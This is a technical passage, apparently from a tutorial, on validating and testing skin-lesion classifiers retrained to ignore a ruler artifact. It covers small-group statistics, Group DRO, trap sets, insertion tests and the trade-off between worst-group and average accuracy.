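With two validation images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 60% of the time has a 36% chance of scoring 100%, and a model that is right 80% of the time has a 36% chance of scoring 50% or lower. If the two models' errors are independent, the better model scores higher only 46% of the time. They tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 15% of the time.

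Twenty images are better but still leave a wide range. If a model classifies 16 of 20 correctly, its measured accuracy *p̂* is 0.8. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for its true accuracy, with *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval runs from 58% to 92%. It narrows slowly as the group grows:

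| Images in the group | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 | 32 | 65% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

In the example with three penalties, if the validation set has 40 malignant lesions without a ruler, the difference between 76% and 82% in that group is two or three images.

Small groups are common in medical data. In the diabetes data used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 cases.

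Mean group accuracy is less noisy because it draws on every group. If a model is right 80% of the time in all four groups of that validation set, the standard error is 6.3 points for the smallest group's accuracy and 1.9 points for mean group accuracy. But the mean can hide one bad group. For example, accuracies of 97%, 97%, 97% and 45% have a mean of 84%.

*ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning by worst-group loss with tuning by total loss. Tuning by worst-group loss improved results for the worst group with 26,000 training points but was unreliable with 260, and the paper advises that total loss is often the safer guide when data are limited. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that, in datasets with many groups, choosing a model by the average of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst group.

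Selecting a model by total validation loss is risky when there is a known shortcut. Total loss is not very noisy, but it favors models that rely on the ruler, and adding more validation images in the same proportions won't change that. Mean group accuracy is a better compromise when the smallest group has only a few dozen validation images.

### Why the lowest and highest scores mislead

Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group, and each group has 20 validation images. The measured worst-group accuracy will average 71% with four groups, 67% with eight and 63% with 16.

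This bias can change which model scores highest. A second model might be right 74% of the time in one group and always right in the other three. Its worst-group score averages 74%, so it will tend to outscore the first model, which averages 71%, even though the second model's true worst-group accuracy is six points lower.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the gaps between groups exaggerate the differences when there are many small groups, and can suggest a disparity even when performance is identical across groups. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, often miss the true value because they describe the uncertainty of an estimate that is already biased.

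Searching many settings inflates the winning model's score, because that model wins partly by luck. Suppose 50 models each have a true accuracy of 80% on malignant lesions without a ruler, and the team tests them on 40 such images. If their errors are independent, the best score will average 93%. Models trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

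The danger is greatest with very small groups. Suppose the validation set has two images from each of two minority groups, and a model is right only 40% of the time in both groups. It has a 2.6% chance of classifying all four images correctly. Among 100 such models with independent errors, there is a 93% chance that at least one does so. The two biases won't reliably cancel, so the selected model's validation score is a poor estimate of its accuracy.

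### When validation scores ranked models wrongly

Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in most of their minority groups, and their validation scores consistently overestimated test scores.

The validation scores also sometimes ranked models wrongly. P-ClArC removes the artifact's direction from a network's features at a layer the user must choose. On the asymmetric hair-colour dataset, validation accuracy was highest at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On the simpler Squares images, both were highest at layer 1. Two images can't represent the variety among faces, though they may represent a group of plain squares fairly well.

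Even on Follicles, which has more minority images, choosing a model by validation score missed a better one. The P-ClArC model with the best validation score had a mean group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images. Changing only how the artifact's direction was estimated would have raised this to 81.1%.

Wrong artifact labels in the validation set made it even harder to choose a good model. The researchers examined the 20 models with the best validation scores for RR-ClArC, which penalizes sensitivity to the artifact. On the symmetric Smiling dataset with correct labels, choosing by validation score gave a good model. With labels from SpRAy, test accuracy varied widely among the 20, but the validation scores did not reflect this. The chosen model's mean group accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 68.7% when the labels were correct.

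The model ranked twelfth would have done about as well as the best one trained with correct labels. So training had produced a good model despite the label errors, but the faulty validation labels kept the researchers from choosing it. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, the researchers describe the choice of model as basically random. The chosen model scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%.

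Errors in the validation set's group labels can change which model looks better. In the ruler dataset, if a ruler detector mislabels 5% of the validation images, the group recorded as "malignant without a ruler" has 56 images, 18 of which do have a ruler. If one model correctly classifies 60% of malignant lesions without a ruler and 98% of those with one, and another correctly classifies 70% of both, their expected accuracies on the recorded group are 72% and 70%. The model that relies more on the ruler therefore gets the higher score.

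Delzer and Bender suggest that Group DRO gave steadier results than P-ClArC and RR-ClArC because it had fewer settings to tune, which left fewer chances for a poor model to score well on the validation images by luck. This is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. They also checked Group DRO after every epoch, often for several hundred epochs, and each check added another candidate model.

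### Dividing the minority images

Minority images are useful for training, validation and testing, but each image can be used for only one of the three. The standard split of MultiNLI puts about 90% of the examples in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues changed this to 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing to measure performance on the rare groups accurately. The same split would put 100 of the 200 malignant lesions without a ruler in the training set, 40 in the validation set and 60 in the test set.

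Holding images out of training for validation may hurt performance less than expected. In the earlier last-layer experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, a quarter of the worst-group images gave two thirds of the improvement. Their selective finetuning method also still worked when they chose its settings with only 1% of the validation group labels (six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA). This may be because most of the settings they tried worked well, so a poor choice did little harm. A method that is sensitive to its settings needs more validation images.

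With cross-validation, the team can use the same images for both training and validation. After setting aside 60 of the 200 lesions for testing, the team divides the other 140 into five parts of 28. It trains five models with the same settings, each on four parts, and validates each on the part left out. All 140 lesions then contribute to the validation score. At 80% accuracy, the confidence interval is about 73% to 86%, compared with 65% to 90% for a single set of 40. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the five models share much of their training data.

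The team should combine the predictions from all five parts before finding the worst group. Averaging the minimums from the five parts would increase the downward bias, since each minimum would come from smaller groups.

### A procedure for the ruler dataset

1. **Set aside the test images first.** All images of the same patient should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise, a model could score well by recognising a patient it saw in training.
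2. **Check the validation labels by hand.** At five seconds per image, checking 2,000 images for rulers takes less than three hours. Doubtful diagnoses in the minority groups need a dermatologist.
3. **Decide on a few settings in advance.** Idrissi and colleagues found that results depended most on the learning rate. Two learning rates and three penalties give six combinations, and the team can add the group-size adjustment for the best one or two. Checking the model at a few fixed points in training adds fewer candidates than checking it after every epoch.
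4. **Compare the settings by cross-validation.** Six combinations and five parts require 30 training runs. Worst-group accuracy is a reasonable criterion if the smallest group has at least 100 images in the combined results. With fewer, mean group accuracy is steadier, though the team should still reject any model with one clearly poor group.
5. **Repeat the best two with new random seeds.** Two more seeds add 20 runs. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 3.4 points over five runs with the same settings. The team should compare averages over the seeds, because picking the best single run rewards luck. More seeds reduce the randomness from training but not the uncertainty from having few validation images.
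6. **Train the final model and test it once.** The final model can use all the images outside the test set, with the chosen settings and number of updates. With 60 test images in the smallest group, a measured accuracy of 80% has an interval of about 68% to 88%.

If only about 20 minority images exist in total, no split will allow a reliable estimate of the model's performance on that group. The team should take its settings from earlier work on similar data, use cross-validation mainly to catch outright failures, and collect more images for testing.

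The team should not use the test images to tune or choose a model, because doing so inflates the reported accuracy. If the team changes the penalty after a poor test result, those images have become validation images, and it needs new ones for the next test.

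## Testing whether the retrained model ignores the artifact

To test whether a retrained model still uses the ruler, a team has to vary the ruler while keeping the lesions the same, or at least comparable. High worst-group accuracy on the test images doesn't prove the model has stopped using it, because rebalancing the classes can also raise that score, as it may have done in the earlier test of last-layer retraining on skin patches.

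### Comparing groups within each class

The four group accuracies give a first indication. A model that treats rulers as a sign of malignancy does better on malignant lesions with a ruler than without one, and better on benign lesions without a ruler than with one. If *A* is the accuracy in a group, the average of these two gaps is a rough measure of reliance:

$$G = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(A_{\text{mal, ruler}} - A_{\text{mal, none}}\right) + \left(A_{\text{ben, none}} - A_{\text{ben, ruler}}\right)\right]$$

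For the three candidate models in the tuning example, *G* is 49 points with the weak penalty, 10 with the medium and 4 with the strong. If accuracy is lower on images with rulers in both classes, the gaps partly cancel. Those images may then be harder to classify for another reason, such as blur.

A model that ignores rulers can still be less accurate on benign lesions with a ruler than on those without one. Doctors tend to measure suspicious lesions, so benign lesions with a ruler may look more like melanoma than other benign lesions. Group accuracies can't separate this from the effect of the ruler itself.

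Unusually high accuracy in a group can also point to a shortcut. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) gives an example from the ISIC 2019 challenge, where average recall for melanoma was 70%. Recall was 80% for melanomas on palms and soles, but training lesions there were more often melanoma, so the location may have inflated that figure. Recall was 53% for melanomas with pen marks, which were more common with other diagnoses in the training data.

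### Reversing the link between artifact and class

Another test uses images in which the artifact predicts the opposite class from the one it predicted in training. Researchers usually report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots a model's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. An AUC below 0.5 means that, given a random malignant image and a random benign one, the model more often than not scores the benign image as more likely to be malignant.

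The table gives the AUC of three rules on different test sets. "Ruler first" ranks every image with a ruler above every image without one, then orders the images within each group by the lesion rule.

| Test set | Ruler rule | Lesion rule | Ruler first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Rulers in half of each class | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Link reversed | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
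| No rulers | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the reversed set, 10% of malignant and 90% of benign lesions have a ruler. In 1% of malignant-benign pairs, only the malignant lesion has a ruler, and in 18%, both or neither do. The AUC of "ruler first" is therefore 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.85 ≈ 0.16. When ruler status is the same, this rule ranks lesions as accurately as the lesion rule does, so a model that scores very low on a reversed set may still have learned about lesions.

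A test set without rulers can also hide the problem. On these images, a model that ranks by ruler first and lesion second has the same AUC as one that ranks by lesion alone. But if its threshold separates images with rulers from those without, it would classify every lesion in this test set as benign. The team should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it plans to use.

For a single artifact, accuracy on a reversed set adds nothing to the four group accuracies, because it is a weighted average of them. Reversed sets are more useful with many artifacts, when most groups are too small to measure separately.

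### The trap-set experiment

Bissoto and colleagues built such sets for dermoscopy in 2020 and named them trap sets. An optimization program divides the images so that artifacts correlate strongly with diagnoses in the training set and, where possible, in the opposite direction in the test set. For example, where possible, it puts most malignant lesions with dark corners in the training set and most benign lesions with dark corners in the test set.

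In their 2022 study of Group DRO, Bissoto and colleagues made the bias adjustable. The bias level, from 0 to 1, is the probability that an image follows the program's split instead of a random one, so level 0 is an ordinary random split. The table shows the correlation between each artifact and malignancy at two higher levels.

| Artifact | Level 0.5, training | Level 0.5, test | Level 1, training | Level 1, test |
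|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.36 | −0.44 |
| Hair | −0.19 | 0.08 | −0.28 | 0.30 |
| Gel borders | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.18 | −0.35 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Rulers | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Ink | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Patches | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.06 | −0.32 |

The correlations reverse for five of the seven artifacts. Patches predict a benign lesion in both sets, and more strongly in the test set, so relying on patches improves a model's score on this test.

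The researchers trained classifiers to separate melanoma from benign lesions in ISIC 2019, excluding the carcinomas. They used 12,360 images for training, 2,060 for validation and 6,182 for testing. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for up to 100 epochs and averaged its predictions over 50 altered copies of each test image. For Group DRO, they grouped the images by diagnosis and all seven artifacts. Each result is the average of ten runs with different random seeds and training-validation splits.

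The validation images had the same bias as the training images because the researchers considered a perfectly unbiased validation set unrealistic. To estimate the best possible result, they also trained an "oracle" version, using information from the test distribution to choose its settings.

They combined Group DRO with NoiseCrop, which changes only the test images. NoiseCrop replaces everything outside the lesion with random noise, then enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. The results at level 1 were:

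| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.58 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 |
| ERM with NoiseCrop | Just over 0.72 |
| Group DRO with NoiseCrop | 0.74 |
| Oracle | 0.77 |

Group DRO raised the AUC by 10 points, but hiding artifacts in the test images with NoiseCrop helped the ERM model even more. The ERM model had evidently learned useful lesion features but made little use of them when artifacts were visible. NoiseCrop also removes information about the lesion's size, so the gain may not come entirely from hiding artifacts.

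At low bias levels, Group DRO did worse than ERM. Artifacts and classes are then correlated similarly in the training and test images, so a model gains by using the artifacts. The researchers suggest that this may make the loss illusory, but Group DRO could also have learned less about the lesions. Comparing the models on a test set where each artifact is equally common in both classes could distinguish the two explanations, because using the artifacts would no longer help.

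A later experiment supports the finding that ERM learns useful lesion features, but it didn't repeat Group DRO. *Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) used the hardest trap sets again and averaged five runs. ERM reached 0.584, and NoiseCrop raised this to 0.727. The paper's new method reached 0.750 without retraining. In this method, a person marks points on the lesion and on the artifacts, and the program keeps only the 10% of last-layer channels that respond most to the lesion relative to the artifacts.

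In earlier experiments on coloured patches, Kumar and colleagues found that Group DRO produced a large gain in the worst group, while Heo and colleagues found a small one.

### Adding or removing the artifact

An insertion test compares a model's output on the same lesion with and without the artifact. Since the lesion stays the same, this avoids the main weakness of comparing groups. If *s*(*x*) is the logarithm of the predicted odds of malignancy, and *x*<sup>+</sup> is image *x* with a ruler added, the average effect over *n* images is:

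$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ s(x_i^{+}) - s(x_i) \right]$$

In the invented dataset, the best ERM model multiplies the odds of malignancy by 81 when a ruler is present, so Δ is ln 81, or about 4.4. Adding a ruler would raise a predicted 20% chance of malignancy to 95%. After successful retraining, Δ should be close to zero. The team should also count how many predictions change class, because increases and decreases can cancel in the average.

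*Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025) reports such a test with coloured patches. The researchers trained four networks to separate melanoma from harmless moles. Half of the moles in the biased training set had a patch beside them, while the unbiased set had no patches. The researchers then gradually blended five different patches into each of ten melanoma images that the models had classified correctly.

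Their sensitivity score is the average size of the change in the model's output per blending step. For a set 𝒳 of equally spaced steps, with *F*(*I<sub>x</sub>*) as the output at step *x*, it is:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left| \nabla_x F(I_x) \right|$$

The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the biased models on test sets with and without patches beside the moles.

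| Network | Sensitivity, unbiased training | Sensitivity, biased training | Accuracy with patches | Accuracy without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.0006 | 0.0053 | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 91.4% | 85.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.0052 | 92.2% | 83.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0002 | 0.0021 | 87.4% | 83.5% |

In the insertion test, adding a patch to melanoma images changed the prediction, on average, from melanoma to harmless in the three biased convolutional networks, but not in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Neither accuracy column shows this error, because neither test set contains melanomas with patches.

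The experiment compared biased and unbiased training, and none of the models was trained with Group DRO. A team can use the same design to test its old ERM model, its retrained model and a model trained only on images without rulers. The retrained model should respond to rulers about as weakly as the model trained without them.

Ten lesions are too few to show that a model is safe. If none of the ten predictions changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If none of 100 changes, the upper limit is about 3%. The team should include several ruler styles, since different scale bars affected the market-approved network very differently in the earlier experiment.

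Comparing accuracy with and without an inserted artifact can understate the model's reliance on it if the team averages over many classes. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added a dark microscope-lens border to between 10% and 90% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained a network on each version. Removing the border from the test images lowered balanced accuracy, the mean accuracy over the classes, by 0.2 to 7.0 points. Only the melanoma images changed, so with nine classes, a 7-point drop means accuracy on melanoma fell by about 63 points.

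Removing a real artifact is harder than adding one. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) points out that artifacts can overlap the lesion, so masking them may also remove medical information. Some artifacts, such as a colour shift from a particular scanner, have no location to mask.

Generated edits can also change features they weren't meant to change. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to vary one clinical feature at a time. When they increased pigmentation, a separate evaluator detected a larger rise in another feature, a blue-white veil over the lesion. Even the 18 classifiers they trained on shuffled diagnoses could give statistically significant responses. A team should therefore compare the size of a response with that of control models, not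 just check its significance. Pasting a ruler beside the lesion is a cleaner edit, but it needs its own control, such as a plain strip of the same size and contrast.

### Saliency maps and probes

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Bissoto and colleagues used ScoreCAM, which masks the image in different ways and measures how the model's score changes. In many malignant images from the trap test, the maps for ERM highlighted a ruler, while those for Group DRO highlighted the lesion. The opposite happened much less often. The researchers hand-picked the published examples from cases where at least one model was wrong, so the examples can't show how common either pattern is.

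Maps can also mislead. *CAMEO*, a 2026 paper on skin-condition diagnosis, notes that high-contrast rulers attract the mapping method as well as the classifier, so a highlighted ruler may partly reflect the method. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which some maps stayed the same after the researchers randomized the model's parameters. Maps are best for finding suspicious features to test by insertion.

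A probe is a small classifier trained to detect the artifact from a network's internal features. If it succeeds, the features contain information about the artifact, but the network may not use that information for diagnosis. After last-layer retraining, for instance, the features can still encode the ruler even if the new layer gives those features no weight. Rane and colleagues probed a network trained only on images without the microscope border. As they strengthened the correlation between border and melanoma in the test images, the probe assigned the border up to 12% of the total importance, although the true figure was zero.

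### Images from other clinics

Images from other sources test the whole model under new conditions, including different patients and cameras. Bissoto and colleagues tested their models on four outside sets:

| Test set | Images | Type | Artifacts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 | Dermoscopic | Dark corners, hair | Group DRO beat ERM at every bias level |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 531 | Ordinary photographs | Ink, hair | Group DRO with NoiseCrop beat ERM at every level |
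| Derm7pt Clinical | 839 | Ordinary photographs | Hair, a few dark corners, different rulers | Group DRO helped only after strongly biased training |
| Derm7pt Dermoscopic | 872 | Dermoscopic | Hair, a few dark corners, different rulers | No gain from Group DRO |

The gains were most consistent where the artifacts resembled those in ISIC 2019. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to avoid known artifacts rather than to rely on clinically meaningful features in general. The results are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it, because the four datasets also differ in patients and equipment. Adding ISIC-style rulers to the Derm7pt images would be a more direct test.

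NoiseCrop lowered performance on every outside set except PAD-UFES-20. The researchers thought the random noise itself was unlikely to be the cause, because NoiseCrop had worked well on ISIC 2019. They found it more plausible that the models had been using other weak clues in the background, which NoiseCrop removed. If so, the outside scores of ERM and Group DRO without NoiseCrop are too optimistic. Natural differences between the lesions in each collection could have lowered performance further.

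In their 2023 study, selecting features inside the network beat NoiseCrop at every bias level. The researchers suggest that this was because replacing the background with noise creates a new kind of image. They also note that NoiseCrop discards useful information in the healthy skin around the lesion. Its poor results on outside images are therefore weak evidence of hidden shortcuts.

A second follow-up, *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023), offers another reason for the small gains on outside images. The study put a coloured square in every training image and varied how often its colour matched the class, from 52% to 80%. It then tested the models on images with the same link between colour and class, a different link, new colours, or no squares.

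Stronger training bias sharply lowered performance when the squares kept their training colours but those colours no longer matched the classes. It had little effect when the squares were absent or had new colours. On everyday photographs, performance changed about nine times as steeply with training bias when the colours were mismatched as when there were no squares. The researchers found the same pattern on skin lesions, and report that their findings held when they added Group DRO to the training methods.

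If an outside set lacks the training artifacts, an ERM model may therefore already do fairly well there, leaving Group DRO little to improve. So the lack of a gain on Derm7pt doesn't show that retraining failed, and a good score on such a set doesn't show that the model ignores the artifacts. Rulers differ from the squares because a missing ruler is itself a clue that a lesion is benign. A model that relies on rulers could therefore still show low sensitivity at a clinic that doesn't use them.

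In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to discard information about the seven artifacts. Its AUC on the trap test was still only 0.51, up from 0.45, but on the dermoscopic images that later studies call Derm7pt, it rose from 0.72 to 0.76. The 2022 study found no gain on those images, despite a much better trap-test result. Trap tests and outside data therefore can't replace each other.

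### An order for the tests

The first two tests need only the team's existing images, so it makes sense to run them before collecting more.

1. **Compare the four groups.** If malignant lesions do worse without a ruler and benign ones do worse with one, the model may still use rulers, or the lesions may differ between the groups.
2. **Add familiar rulers to the same lesions.** A clear change in the output, compared with the control models, means that retraining has failed to remove the reliance. The team should check the artifact labels and regularization, and retrain the whole network if it has refitted only the last layer.
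3. **Add unfamiliar rulers.** If only these change the output, the model has learned to ignore particular rulers, and the training set needs more styles.
4. **Reverse the correlations of other artifacts.** A fall in AUC suggests that the model relies on something other than the ruler. Inserting each artifact separately can identify which one.
5. **Test on images from other clinics.** If the model fails here after passing the other tests, the cause may be an unlabelled artifact, a different camera or unfamiliar kinds of lesion. Saliency maps can suggest candidates, and the team can then test them by insertion.

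## Weighing the worst-group gain against the loss in average accuracy

Retraining with Group DRO usually lowers average accuracy because, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, ERM optimizes the average directly and Group DRO does not. Whether the drop matters depends on what caused it.

### Where the loss comes from

The most visible cause of the drop in average accuracy is the loss of a useful clue, the ruler. The combined rule from the missing-group example, which labels every lesion without a ruler benign and otherwise follows the lesion rule, is right on 94% of the full ruler dataset. Ignoring the ruler lowers accuracy by nine percentage points on images like these. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues more generally that a model using only stable features, whose link with the class never changes, is unlikely to be the best model in any one setting.

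This part of the loss rarely matters after deployment. In a clinic without rulers, the combined rule classifies every lesion as benign, just as the ruler rule does. The ruler is a useful clue only if its link with malignancy holds and whoever reads the output doesn't already know the doctor's opinion.

The same paper proposes relearning the unstable feature in each new setting, using the stable model's predictions in place of diagnoses. The method's guarantee requires the stable and unstable features to be independent within each class. This is probably not true of rulers, because among benign lesions, doctors tend to measure the ones that look suspicious.

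Average accuracy also falls because the model fits the large groups less closely. With early stopping on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average training accuracy of 87.5% for Group DRO and 91.3% for ERM. Some of ERM's advantage may come from the misleading feature, but any decline in recognising the lesion itself would lower accuracy in every clinic.

Past some point, favouring the small groups more strongly lowers worst-group accuracy as well as average accuracy. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) varied a setting from 0 to 2, with higher values giving minority groups a larger margin. Average accuracy fell steadily as the setting rose, while worst-group accuracy generally peaked around 1.

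Subsampling also leaves less data for training. If it removes most examples of an uncommon kind of mole, the model may misclassify such moles wherever it is used.

Stronger regularization can keep the network from learning fine detail and so reduce average accuracy, but this doesn't always happen. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the strong penalty lowered ERM's average test accuracy by 1.6 points on Waterbirds but raised it by one point on CelebA.

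Removing a misleading feature can also lower accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that this can happen even when every class appears equally often with the feature. They attribute the drop to which solution a large model learns from the many that fit the training data. Robust self-training removed the feature without lowering overall accuracy, so the loss is sometimes avoidable.

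A team can check whether the new model lost accuracy only because it stopped using rulers by comparing the two models' AUC on images without rulers, and then on images with them. Within each set, the ruler can't help rank malignant lesions above benign ones, so a lower AUC for the new model suggests that it has become worse at reading lesions.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the old model is right on 97% of images where ruler and diagnosis agree (malignant with a ruler or benign without one) and on 60% where they conflict. The new model scores 93% and 88%. If a share *c* of the images in use are conflicting, the new model's advantage in average accuracy is:

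$$0.28c - 0.04(1 - c) = 0.32c - 0.04$$

Retraining raises average accuracy when *c*, the share of conflicting images, exceeds 12.5%. This break-even share is the loss on agreeing images divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on conflicting images, here 4 / (4 + 28).

Conflicting images make up only 10% of the ruler dataset, so the old model is more accurate than the retrained one on a random test set, at 93.3% versus 92.5%. That result is weak evidence of how the models would compare at a clinic that uses rulers differently.

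Now let a missed melanoma cost ten times as much as a false alarm. If *m* and *b* are the shares of malignant and benign lesions in use, and *m<sub>c</sub>* and *b<sub>c</sub>* are the shares that are malignant and conflicting or benign and conflicting, the new model costs less when:

$$\frac{10\,m_c + b_c}{10\,m + b} > 0.125$$

The threshold is still 12.5%, but each melanoma now counts ten times. The table shows both calculations for settings where a fifth of the lesions are malignant. It gives weighted errors per 1,000 lesions, with one false alarm counting as 1.

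| Use of rulers | Conflicting images | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | 10% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 188 | 210 |
| No rulers | 20% | 89.6% | 92.0% | 824 | 296 |
| Rulers in half of each class | 50% | 78.5% | 90.5% | 602 | 266 |
| Rulers with every lesion | 80% | 67.4% | 89.0% | 380 | 236 |

The extra weight given to missed melanomas matters most in a clinic without rulers, because every melanoma there is a conflicting case. The new model is more accurate in such a clinic once more than 12.5% of lesions are malignant, but with the extra weight included, it is better once more than 1.4% are. With the training mix, the old model is better by both measures, because conflicting images make up 10% of each class and the extra weight cancels out.

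These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The measured accuracies hold in the new clinic. If the new model's true accuracy on conflicting images were 80%, the break-even share would rise from 12.5% to 16.7%.
- Each model is equally accurate on malignant and benign lesions within the agreeing images, and likewise within the conflicting ones.
- Correct classifications cost nothing, and both models keep their current thresholds. With these costs, a well-calibrated model should flag any lesion with more than a 9% chance of malignancy (1 in 11), so the team should adjust both thresholds before comparing costs.
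- Every missed melanoma does the same harm.

The last assumption is the weakest, because a doctor who measured a lesion is already suspicious and may order a biopsy whatever the program's output. Suppose a missed melanoma is still as bad as ten false alarms when the image has no ruler, but less bad when it has one. The new model then does less harm overall, even with the training mix, as long as missing a melanoma photographed with a ruler is less bad than about seven false alarms.

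### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Each group contains one class, so its accuracy is either a sensitivity or a specificity at the chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises accuracy in both malignant groups and lowers it in both benign ones. A gain in the worst group may therefore come only from a changed threshold. Comparing the models' sensitivity at the same specificity avoids this problem. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a benchmark for medical images, reports each group's sensitivity at 80% specificity.

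Worst-group accuracy also does not measure precision, the share of lesions classified as malignant that are malignant. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

In a clinic without rulers where 2% of lesions are malignant, the old example model flags 414 of 10,000 lesions, and 29% of those are malignant. The new model flags 862, and 20% are malignant. It finds 176 of the 200 melanomas, up from 120, but the clinic has to follow up more than twice as many lesions.

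Calibration is a separate property again. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the lesions it gives a 30% chance of malignancy are malignant. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the two figures. If bin *k* holds *n<sub>k</sub>* of *n* images, with a mean prediction *p<sub>k</sub>* and an observed malignant share *o<sub>k</sub>*, it is:

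$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \left| o_k - p_k \right|$$

Group balancing shifts the predicted probabilities, so a doctor who reads the percentages needs the calibration error as well as the accuracies. The team should calculate it separately for images with and without rulers, because probabilities that are too high in one set can cancel those that are too low in the other when both fall in the same bin.

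### When the worst group is simply hard

Malignant lesions without a ruler may include many early melanomas that dermatologists also find difficult. Further training on such a group can reduce accuracy on other groups with almost no gain on this one. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient groups, lists differences in unavoidable uncertainty between groups as one reason DRO may do poorly. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes a milder objective that averages the losses of the *k* worst groups.

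*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) instead compares each group's loss with the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type could reach on that group, *L<sub>g</sub>*<sup>★</sup>:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) - L_g^{\star} \right]$$

Suppose one group has a loss of 0.52 and could reach 0.50, while another has a loss of 0.30 and could reach 0.10. Group DRO favours the first group, and this objective favours the second, whose loss can fall further.

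The correction doesn't transfer directly to artifact groups. Each of the four groups contains only one class, so a model can reach zero loss on any one of them by always predicting that class, as with the separate heads in Multi-Expert DRO. *L<sub>g</sub>*<sup>★</sup> is therefore zero for every group, and the objective becomes ordinary Group DRO. A team needs outside evidence of how hard each group is, such as dermatologists' accuracy on the same images. It can also add rulers to the images of malignant lesions that lack them. If the model's accuracy barely changes, the lesions themselves are probably hard to classify.

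### Whether to accept the trade

Zong and colleagues argue that protecting the worst-off group suits diagnosis, because the aim is to do the best for every patient. They contrast this with equalizing accuracy, which often comes from lowering accuracy for the best-off group. In their view, equality matters more when patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds. When the shortcut is an artifact, high worst-group accuracy also limits the loss in accuracy if a clinic changes how it takes photographs and the share of conflicting cases shifts.

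Others object to any loss in accuracy for patients whose images the old model classified accurately. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) sets the condition that no group may do worse than under ERM. The new model in the break-even example fails this condition because accuracy on agreeing images falls from 97% to 93%.

Group DRO can lower average performance on skin images. Kumar and colleagues tested it with the group-size adjustment on photographs labelled by skin tone. It raised the AUC for malignant lesions on the darkest skin from 0.81 to 0.88, but lowered the AUC for non-neoplastic conditions on the same skin tones from 0.86 to 0.79. The average AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.78.

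Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, contend that even small drops in accuracy are unacceptable in medicine, and that spending more computing power can avoid them. Their method, SPARE, trains a separate model for each patient group. At use, another network predicts the patient's group and selects the model. Each model trains on everyone's images, with the weight:

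$$w(x) = e^{-d(x)}, \qquad d(x) = \alpha d_c(x) + (1 - \alpha) d_g(x)$$

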